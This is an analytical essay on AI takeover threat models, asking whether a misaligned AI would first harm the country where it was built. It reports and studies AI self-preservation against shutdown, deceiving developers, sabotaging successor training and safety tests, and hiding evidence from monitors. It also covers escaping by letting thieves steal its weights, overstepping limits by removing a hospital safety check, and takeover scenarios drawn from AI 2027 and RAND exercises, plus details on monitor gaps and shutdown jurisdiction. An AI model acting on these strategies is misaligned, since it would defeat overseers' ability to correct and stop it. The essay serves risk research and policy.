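Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares oppose building superintelligent AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement, they outline roughly the order in which they expect such a system to act. It would first avoid anything that might make people suspicious or lead them to shut it down. It would then seek to have copies of itself where people couldn't see them, followed by supplies and manufacturing that it controlled and could defend. Only at the end would it remove people's ability to interfere. Until then, it would have an incentive to hide any evidence that might lead "some state actor" to intervene.

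Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the field's most pessimistic writers, have the AI hide from states before it confronts them. Their sequence does not single out the home state, because any state that noticed the AI would be a problem. In a separate list about competition, the AI stops its developer and other projects from building powerful AIs that could compete with it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this goal urgent because the AI does not control the deadline, and they think it might force a young AI to act prematurely. The AI would have this motive to act against its developer even if the developer had no off switch, and it would have the same motive to act against a foreign laboratory that was close to building such an AI.

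### The price of failure

The rule for waiting compares only chances of success. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that a system's choice to go rogue also depends on how bad failure would be for it, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, and how good its best honest alternative is. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and live under a false identity, and she might go to prison. If she likes her job, she may well choose to stay in it rather than attempt the theft.

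The same comparison works for an AI, using invented values. Suppose success is worth 100 to it after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means, failure is worth 0, and continued obedience is worth 40. It should then rebel only if its chance of success is above 0.4. If failure is worth −50, perhaps because the developer would retrain the system to work against its present goals, the threshold rises to 0.6. A system with a 0.2 chance now and a heavily discounted 0.12 chance later would not rebel at either time and would keep working.

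Exposure changes this if the developer is about to delete or retrain the system whatever it does. Obeying may then be worth no more to the system than a failed attempt, so even a small chance of success becomes attractive. A developer that wants to avoid a desperate attack at home therefore has a reason to leave the system something to lose. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny and colleagues suggest, for example, paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. An AI that accepted would be trading with the actor most able to stop it. They think an AI with no reasonable chance of taking over the world might accept for want of better options, while one powerful enough to succeed probably would not.

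Carlsmith observes that much of the classic writing on AI risk avoids these complications by imagining a superintelligent system that can take over very easily and by many routes. Such a system can ignore what it would lose by failing and choose a route it has no inhibitions against, so even a slight preference for power is enough to motivate a takeover. When failure is likely, the argument depends on the details of what the system wants and what it can do, both of which developers can influence. Carlsmith compares this to the way societies prevent crime, by making it hard to commit and by teaching children that it is wrong.

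### Whether the two sides would fight at all

Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI might see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. But states often see one another as threats and mostly do not fight, because war destroys things they could have divided between them. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this reasoning, known as the bargaining model of war, to humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power.

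Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. Each can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4. War still happens in this model when the sides disagree about the odds or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

When two sides disagree about their odds of winning, there can be no division that both would accept. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are unusually likely between humans and AI because nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars between them to learn from, and many people may assume that an AI can never be more than a docile servant.

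Trust breaks down when one side is growing stronger. If the AI's chance of winning is again 0.2 now and 0.6 later, and war again destroys a fifth of the total, people who fight now can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Later, the AI could expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, so it would leave people at most 0.52. It might promise today to accept less, but nobody could hold it to that once it was stronger. People therefore do better to attack early, and an AI that foresees this may attack first. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that fear of the other's next move could push either side into attacking, even though each would rather cooperate.

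The AI therefore has a reason to wait while it grows stronger, and its opponents have a reason to act sooner. The home state may strike first. If officials shut down the country's data centers and this also stops its hospitals' records systems, the state suffers the damage even though the AI attacked nobody. In Mohseni's model, people likewise halt the move to more powerful AI when they expect worse terms later, even if a credible promise from the AI would have left both sides better off. But people can react to a shift in power only if they notice it, so an AI could also avoid the fight by hiding its growing ability.

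Language models can follow the argument for attacking before the balance of power shifts. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play rival states in simulated nuclear crises. In every game between a rising and a declining power, the models' reasoning included the idea of acting before it was too late. The scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and the models were playing governments, so the games don't show whether a model would reason this way about its own developer.

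Goldstein doubts that an off switch leaves much room for compromise, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute. This is the closest the bargaining model comes to the home-state argument, since the dispute would be with whoever held the switch. But Goldstein also suggests that fighting between AI and humans could resemble a civil war, and research on civil wars finds that states with weak political institutions are especially vulnerable, so the first battlefield could be a country that had only imported its AI systems.

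War may also be unlikely. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that a misaligned AGI would be much more likely to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them than to subjugate or eradicate them, because groups and species with conflicting goals have often found ways to coexist. This precedent is weaker if one side has nothing to lose. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people concedes at most what it gains from their help plus what it would lose in a conflict with them. If it could produce 70% of its full output without them, and a conflict would reduce that by another 10 percentage points, it would concede at most 40% of the resources.

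Mohseni shows that this bargaining power goes to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, not to humanity as a whole, because interchangeable suppliers undercut one another. A home state with the only data centers able to run the system would have a lot of it, while a country that supplied nothing the system needed would have none. On this reasoning, the system has a motive to treat its home state better than other countries as long as it depends on that state.

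### A developer worth keeping

A misaligned system also has a reason to want its developer to do well, because the developer makes the next generation of AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes how leading companies are delegating AI research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI led, meaning that agents did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the results, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. On the company's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them.

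A misaligned agent in this position has the access of a trusted employee. Pistillo and colleagues fear that it could tamper with the data or reward signals used to train a more capable successor, and then sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. The successor could do the same to the model after it, so that each generation inherits the misalignment of the one before and is more able to act on it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". The cycle is a forecast, and people at these companies still set the general direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

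Destroying the developer would be a mistake for such an agent, because the company pays for the computers, runs the training and delivers the resulting models to customers. The developer's trust also protects the system. If that trust cut the developer's chance of stopping the system from 0.5 to 0.1, the system's chance of surviving the year would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68, and it would keep its influence over later models. It would even have a reason to defend the company against a government that wanted to close it. The harm would come later, through models that people in many countries relied on.

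Bostrom describes an AI that does not resist shutdown at all, because it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has a similar goal. It might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that leads the engineers who examine the failure to trust their next design more. Step 1 of the home-state argument fails for this AI, even though it is misaligned, because it does not need to stay in operation to advance its goal.

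Both cases require a system that cares what its successors will pursue. That assumption has some basis, because keeping one's goals intact is the one item on Bostrom's list of common drives that Gallow's analysis supported. But a system that wanted only to finish its present task would gain nothing in either case.

A misaligned system that can influence its developer's next model has a reason to protect the developer, because that model could carry on its goals. Without that influence, the next model is a competitor and will probably replace it, which is the danger Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. The system would then have a reason to act against its developer, but sabotaging a training run so that it looked like an ordinary failure would be less risky than an open attack. If a foreign laboratory were about to finish its own model first, that laboratory would be the more urgent target.

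## Who can switch a system off, and in which country

Whether a misaligned system's main obstacles are all in one country depends on where its computers are, who owns them and who can give those owners orders. For a developer in the United States, step 2 of the home-state argument is nearly true as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights. It is less accurate for developers in most other countries, and for any developer once copies run on other people's machines.

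### Where the computers are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% in all other countries combined, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI, a research group, derives these shares from customs records, and its figure for China includes chips made in China.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a University of Oxford survey of the cloud regions, or clusters of large data centers, of nine companies that rent out computing power. The survey found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. The United States thus had only a fifth of these regions, although it has nearly three quarters of the computing power. The survey leaves out private data centers and small local providers, but it still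 suggests that a developer can serve a model from dozens of countries while doing most of the computing in one.

Epoch AI's national totals suggest that most of the American developers' computing is in the United States, but they don't show how much of OpenAI's or Anthropic's is abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, but most leading developers run their models on chips they don't own. Some of the American developers' computing is moving abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a data center project in Abu Dhabi, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, includes 5 gigawatts of announced capacity in the United Arab Emirates.

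China's largest data centers are much smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, which American export rules generally allow, so a Chinese developer could run its model on American-owned machines in a third country. China would be the home state and the third country the hosting state, but the United States, China's main rival, would have authority over the company that owned the machines.

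### What each actor can do

The developer has the most direct control over a system, but it can't switch off a powerful model at a single point. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that such a model runs on many computers at once. The developer also has to notice that something is wrong. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work and alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Those results come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so they may not describe Anthropic's current monitoring.

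A cloud operator can disconnect its machines or close a developer's account. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But an operator usually knows less than the developer about how the model is behaving, so it may need a warning before it acts.

Power suppliers know even less. They can cut off a building, but large data centers have backup generators, and a wider cut would black out the neighbors too. A government would probably make the decision. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organization RAND, mentions cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region as a local option with less collateral damage than the worldwide measures it examines. Governments could also bomb a data center, as happens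 in the United Arab Emirates in one fictional scenario.

#### The home state

In the United States, a specific government power to order a shutdown exists only as a proposal. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely. A company that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day. It could appeal the order but would have to obey in the meantime.

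The government could use this power only after an incident. Incidents would include a model hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with a lawful shutdown, and unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and it covers only companies that offer the technology to others. It might therefore not cover an unreleased model, even if the developer's own staff already used the model for research.

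Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI kill switch bill in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. In late November he still wanted Congress to pass it during the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). In a statement from Lieu's office, one of the bill's supporters pointed out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Until that changes, officials depend on the developer's cooperation or on more general legal powers that weren't written for a runaway AI.

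#### Hosting states and foreign regulators

International law gives states two main ways to claim authority over a data center. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its territory, so the hosting state can send police to the building. Under the nationality principle, a state has authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the state where the operator has its headquarters can give the operator orders.

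Through the second route, the United States could reach many data centers abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little about its projects. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the American share could be higher too.

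A government can have a legal claim over a data center without being able to control it. Two governments can give the same data center opposite orders, and the outcome then depends on what each can enforce and which one the company chooses to obey. The United States and China already have laws that reach their companies' foreign data centers, but those laws cover access to data. Neither country has shown that it could use them to shut down a model abroad if the host country objected.

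The European Commission has a narrower power that is already in force. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal would end sales in the EU, but the developer could keep running the model elsewhere.

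### A model that runs in three countries

Suppose a company in California trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in a hundred countries. It does 70% of the model's work in Texas and 20% in Ireland, on machines rented from an American cloud company, and the other 10% in Japan, on machines rented from a Japanese company. The table shows how much of this work each actor could stop on its own if the AI Kill Switch Act became law and applied to the incident.

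| Actor | Means | Share of the work it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Shut the model down at every site | 100% |
| US government | Order the developer to do so | 100% |
| American cloud company | Disconnect its machines in Texas and Ireland | 90% |
| Texas power supplier | Cut the supply and wait for the generators to run out of fuel | 70% |
| Irish government | Close the Irish site | 20% |
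| Japanese government | Close the Japanese site | 10% |
| European Commission | Make the developer withdraw the model from the EU | Sales in the EU only |

Step 2 holds in this case. Only the developer and its government can shut the model down everywhere, and the next most powerful actor is another American company. If Ireland and Japan both closed their sites, the model would keep running in Texas.

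If the developer were Irish and everything else stayed the same, the Irish government could try to stop all the work by giving the developer orders. But the US government could stop 90% of it without Ireland's help, because the Texas site is on American territory and an American company runs the machines in Ireland. The US government would therefore be nearly as great a threat to a misaligned system from an Irish company as the Irish government would. According to ITPro's account of the Oxford census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centers that are both on their own territory and domestically owned. Most other home states would be in Ireland's position or a weaker one.

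### Once copies run elsewhere

A government order to the developer cannot shut down a copy of the model's weights on a server the developer doesn't control. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover most such copies, such as a stolen one held by a criminal gang, because it applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

A copy of an AI system that escapes its developer need not leave the country. Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, the most advanced models, so others hold a great deal of suitable hardware. Nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so an escaped American system would find more suitable hardware in other American data centers than in the rest of the world combined.

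To escape American authority, the system would need machines that are outside the United States and not controlled by an American company. Suppose American companies run 48% of the 18% of the world's AI computing power that is outside the United States and China. That is about 9% of the world total, which leaves another 9% plus China's 10%, or roughly a fifth, outside American authority. This estimate is rough because it combines a share of investment with a share of chips. Still, it shows that a copy outside American authority would have a good chance of being in China, whose government has ample means to shut it down.

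Many copies are harder to stop than one. If the authorities have an independent 90% chance of finding and stopping each of 20 copies, their chance of stopping all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With copies in many countries, the system would have little reason to single out its home state.

New chips could restore some control from a distance. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid authorization. Whoever issued the authorizations could stop a copy in any country by refusing to renew them. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that engineers would have to harden it against determined attempts to bypass it and countries would have to agree to build it into all advanced chips. Most of the chips in the Oxford census came from the American company Nvidia, so if the US government controlled the authorizations,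 it would become an even greater obstacle to AI systems everywhere.

### Emergency measures and whom they would hurt

If copies of an AI system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider global measures. Vermeer examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice, and concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

The most violent way to switch off an AI is to set off nuclear warheads at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the pulse inside tenfold, and large data centers may have similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack might black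 out whole countries while leaving many of the AI's computers intact, although they would eventually need power too. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back.

Shutting down the internet would stop copies of an AI from spreading and coordinating, but it would not remove them. One way is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Of the 12 organizations that run its central servers, nine are based in the United States and three in allied countries. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, which most people could not do. Another way is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Cutting all the physical connections would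 involve more than a thousand exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other paths.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative and could escape control. Designers could give the vermin an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Strict limits on the hunter/killer AI might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

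These measures would do damage far beyond the home state, but the damage would come from the response, not the AI. If American officials got the big internet exchange in Frankfurt closed, German hospitals and banks could lose their connections even though the AI had never touched them. Such losses are separate from the harm an AI does directly, because they depend on what frightened officials choose and not on the AI's goals. They are also poor evidence for step 4. All three measures could hurt the United States badly, and a nuclear pulse over foreign data centers could hurt other countries first.

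Ordinary shutdowns have the same effect on a small scale. If the Californian company turns its model off, a hospital in Osaka that relies on it loses the service at the same moment as one in Houston. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials writing its rules to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

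### Places where nobody is watching

Harm may also begin in places where people are unlikely to notice a misaligned system, wherever its developer is based. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) proposes that civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states increase the expected harm from loss of control. An army in danger of losing might deploy a system that nobody had tested properly. A government that had lost many of its officials might let AI take over intelligence work or decisions that people used to make. The confusion of war would also make it harder to notice misbehaviour, identify the system responsible and intervene.

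The evidence for this is thin. Kempkey and colleagues call it the most speculative of their three hypotheses and decline to put numbers on it, because numbers would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The hypothesis depends on smaller states and armed groups getting AI systems capable enough to be dangerous. The effect could be the opposite if AI helped overworked officials without replacing them, or made monitoring easier. The hypothesis is about where people would deploy AI carelessly, and does not predict that a system would seek out such places itself.

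An escaped system might move to a country with weak oversight to avoid detection, but it would need powerful computers there. In the Oxford census, Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in a public cloud, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Many countries with weak oversight would therefore be poor places for a large model to run.

A misaligned AI could also do damage in a country that cannot shut it down. For example, a ministry in a country at war might use an American model that runs in Europe, and the model might mislead the ministry for months. The ministry could cut its own connection but could not shut the model down. The American developer could shut it down, but might not be watching closely enough to know that it should.

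## Written scenarios and crisis exercises

Several groups have written detailed stories about misaligned AI or staged crises in which people play governments, companies and sometimes the AI itself. Fiction can't establish what a real system would do, but a story's writer has to decide what the AI does next and who suffers for it, while an argument about incentives can leave both open. In the two most detailed stories, the AI deceives its developer first and gets around its home state without attacking it. The violence then starts abroad or reaches every country at once.

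### A home state that the AI needs

The best-known story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. The writers started in the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and scrapped and restarted the draft many times. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. It splits into two endings soon after OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect that their best model is misaligned.

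That model, Agent-4, outperforms people at AI research. In September 2027, an older model finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. When the researchers' warning reaches the newspapers, the US government sets up a joint committee with the company to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

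OpenBrain and the US government can both still stop Agent-4 at this point. Agent-4 acts covertly against OpenBrain first. Its job is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then works out from OpenBrain's internal messages what evidence would alarm the committee, and makes sure that no such evidence appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

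By the end of 2027 in the scenario, senior officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress talk to Agent-5 directly. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could plausibly launch a coup at this stage, but people could probably still pull the plug. It therefore gives good advice and trades favors between politicians instead of attacking, and it breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, Agent-5 captures the US government to such an extent that officials are very unlikely to shut it down.

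The home state then becomes the AI's main source of supplies. In 2028, DeepCent's AI, also misaligned, recognizes what Agent-5 is doing and agrees to work with it against humanity. Each AI tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments hand over factories to keep up. By the end of the year, these factories make a million robots a month. In 2029, the two countries make peace and replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of both earlier AIs. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

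Americans die no earlier than anyone else in this ending, and before that they enjoy a booming economy, cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. But the United States loses control over its own decisions early. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that people probably last had a plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, when Agent-5 was winning over Washington. DeepCent's AI manipulates Beijing in the same way during 2028. The home state therefore probably suffers first, by some months, if harm means a government's loss of power, as in Musk's warning to China's leaders, but not if it means death or destruction.

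Agent-4 never tries to escape from OpenBrain's data centers. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call escape possible but less likely, because people would eventually notice and the AI would lose more than it gained. They also give reasons they could be wrong. Agent-4 might find it hard to build a successor that shared its goals. A company in a hurry might respond to a failed escape with weak fixes, so getting caught might do the AI little harm. Copies outside the company could act quickly and aggressively, because they wouldn't need anyone's approval.

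### Buterin's objection

An AI could kill people in every country at once only if it could overwhelm every country's defenses. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. He finds this inconsistent with a scenario in which medicine cures cancer and even aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should at least be able to put air filters and sensors in people's buildings.

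Buterin gives rough numbers for germs that spread through the air. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut transmission by a factor of 4, devices that immediately alerted people when they were infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures might cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, each would now infect about 0.83, and the outbreak would shrink. Sensors that detected unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard to infect the whole world without anyone noticing.

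These defenses could be useful without saving everyone, since Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. If Consensus-1 valued its present position 90% as highly as killing everyone, and placed no value on a failed attempt, then by Carlsmith's comparison of payoffs it should attack only if it had more than a 90% chance of success.

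The defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. It must also not control public information to the point that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin is more hopeful about defending against hacking than most security experts, because developers could use a powerful bug-finding AI to remove the flaws in critical software before releasing it. He recommends that people guard against persuasion by using their own AI, running on their own devices, to check what other AIs tell them.

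If Buterin is right, an attack would hit some countries harder than others, so it would matter again which country built the AI. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AIs have their firmest hold on the American and Chinese governments and armed forces. A smaller country that ran its own defenses might survive an attack that succeeded in the United States. The home state would then suffer most because its officials had trusted the AI most. The four-step argument gives a different reason. But a rich home state might also have the best filters and sensors, in which case the worst losses would fall on countries that couldn't afford them.

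In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that a rival company with a friendly AI could prepare for any particular kind of attack. But in the scenario's race ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so no friendly superintelligent AI exists to build the defenses. OpenBrain's AI could also drive rival companies out of business, sabotage their work, or fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting only the few that would stop it. Kokotajlo thinks even a friendly AI would probably lose if it were six months behind.

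Tom Davidson, another participant, doubted that six months would matter so much when both an AI takeover and a national program of air filters would take years. He also thought the AI would risk exposure by holding back good ideas, because OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defenses and see whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo replied that some employees might then conclude the AI was evil, but that too few would agree for the company to act.

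Kokotajlo suspects that a real attack would be much messier than the one in *AI 2027*, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, and acknowledges that the authors were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. A war would harm some countries before others. The simultaneous deaths in the scenario are partly a result of keeping the story short, so they are weak evidence that a misaligned AI would treat all countries alike.

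Kokotajlo also said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. The same group's next story starts from almost exactly that situation.

### An AI that lets thieves take it

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work, and because the copies can't agree on a story, their lies contradict each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models. Agent-4 has acted against its developer for months, but it doesn't resist the shutdown, which harms nobody.

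Kokotajlo later called this a flaw. In comments published with the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), he admits that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" and says that realistically it would probably resist, perhaps by escaping. In the new story, Agent-4 escapes, and OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind.

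The first deaths in this version occur in a hospital network that uses NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses its drugs. To make the program faster, the AI removes a rarely triggered safety check, although it knows that overdoses could result, and it doesn't tell the engineers. Four patients in intensive care die. Their deaths have nothing to do with Agent-4 or with shutdown. The AI wasn't acting against the patients, who couldn't have stopped it and were harmed because their hospital was a customer.

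Agent-4 meanwhile prepares for the day when OpenBrain discovers its misalignment. It could copy itself out of the company, but it would then have little computing power, no excuse if anyone caught it and no powerful allies. Chinese hackers regularly try to steal OpenBrain's models, so Agent-4, which still handles security, lets the next attempt succeed and hides the evidence so well that even the hackers don't know they had help. At DeepCent, Agent-4 finds an ally in the company's AI, Deep-1, which is also misaligned. DeepCent later improves Deep-1 and renames it Deep-2.

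In late October 2027, the US president orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4. DeepCent freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent its weights to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud companies around the world. In November it posts the weights all over the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance and offering to help their countries catch up. Gloor imagined a similar offer to foreign governments. The AI Futures Project argues that the offer might work because these countries fear falling behind without Agent-4, whereas the United States and China have good AI of their own and lose little by rejecting it.

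Washington threatens to punish any government that runs Agent-4. It also offers a share of 15% of America's AI computing power, with access to Elaris's trustworthy model, to countries that let American inspectors into their large data centers. Over a dozen states, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously begin to use Agent-4, becoming hosting states by choice. Agent-4 secretly helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs so that these governments become desperate enough to give it more power. Some governments then put it in charge of cyberdefense and policing, and crime falls sharply. The crime wave mainly threatens people in the countries that Agent-4 is trying to win over, not in the country that shut it down.

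The United States can no longer switch Agent-4 off by giving orders to OpenBrain, but it is still a target because it has enough computing power to build a much stronger AI. Agent-4 and Deep-2 turn other governments against it, and some of them launch cyberattacks to slow American AI down. The first military strike comes on December 4, when a drone swarm from Iran, which is under Agent-4's influence, hits a large data center in the United Arab Emirates. The data center belongs to Elaris, an American company that did not build Agent-4. The United States responds by destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure, so a country that took Agent-4 in is also harmed.

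The two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10% and settle for a bargain. Deep-2 will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the United States and its allies the rest. A public treaty, which the AIs need to protect their private deal, shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months of 2028 and throws economies into disarray. In reality, most of that computing power is in the United States, so a proportional cut would fall mainly on the home state.

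In the long run, the United States leads a world government, although humanity has lost three quarters of space. The Chinese Communist Party falls from power and realizes too late that Deep-2 had betrayed it. Deep-2 is a better example than Agent-4 of a misaligned AI ruining its home state, but China's government falls only after Deep-2 has secured its own share, and an American AI helps to overthrow the government.

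Kokotajlo finds this course of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar upheavals followed by a grand treaty happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Tabletop exercises put people in the roles of decision-makers during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of one called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. RAND designed it for 10 to 16 players, who act as the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations.

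Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems in the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports arrive of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

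The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw that they couldn't prepare to fight China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. A wrong guess in the first week could therefore cause a confrontation between two countries that were both under attack by the AI.

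Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, players in every run called international cooperation vital, including with China, and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before such a crisis. They also wanted to strike back at the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, has examined the drawbacks of those weapons separately. Some players suggested asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that people might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

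Smith and colleagues do not say who built the agents, so the exercise has no identified home state. Its players wanted a reliable way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner, which suggests that the home state might not be obvious in a real attack either. RAND included American casualties because it wanted to know how American officials would react, so the deaths in Los Angeles are not evidence that the United States would suffer first.

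### Unplugging the servers

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger joined an exercise in Washington with a group that included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. The scenario was based on *AI 2027*. After the AI unmistakably went rogue, the players shut AI down internationally by unplugging all the servers, which is what the home-state argument assumes a misaligned AI would fear most. It took them a few months to do this properly. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players judged that they had lost.

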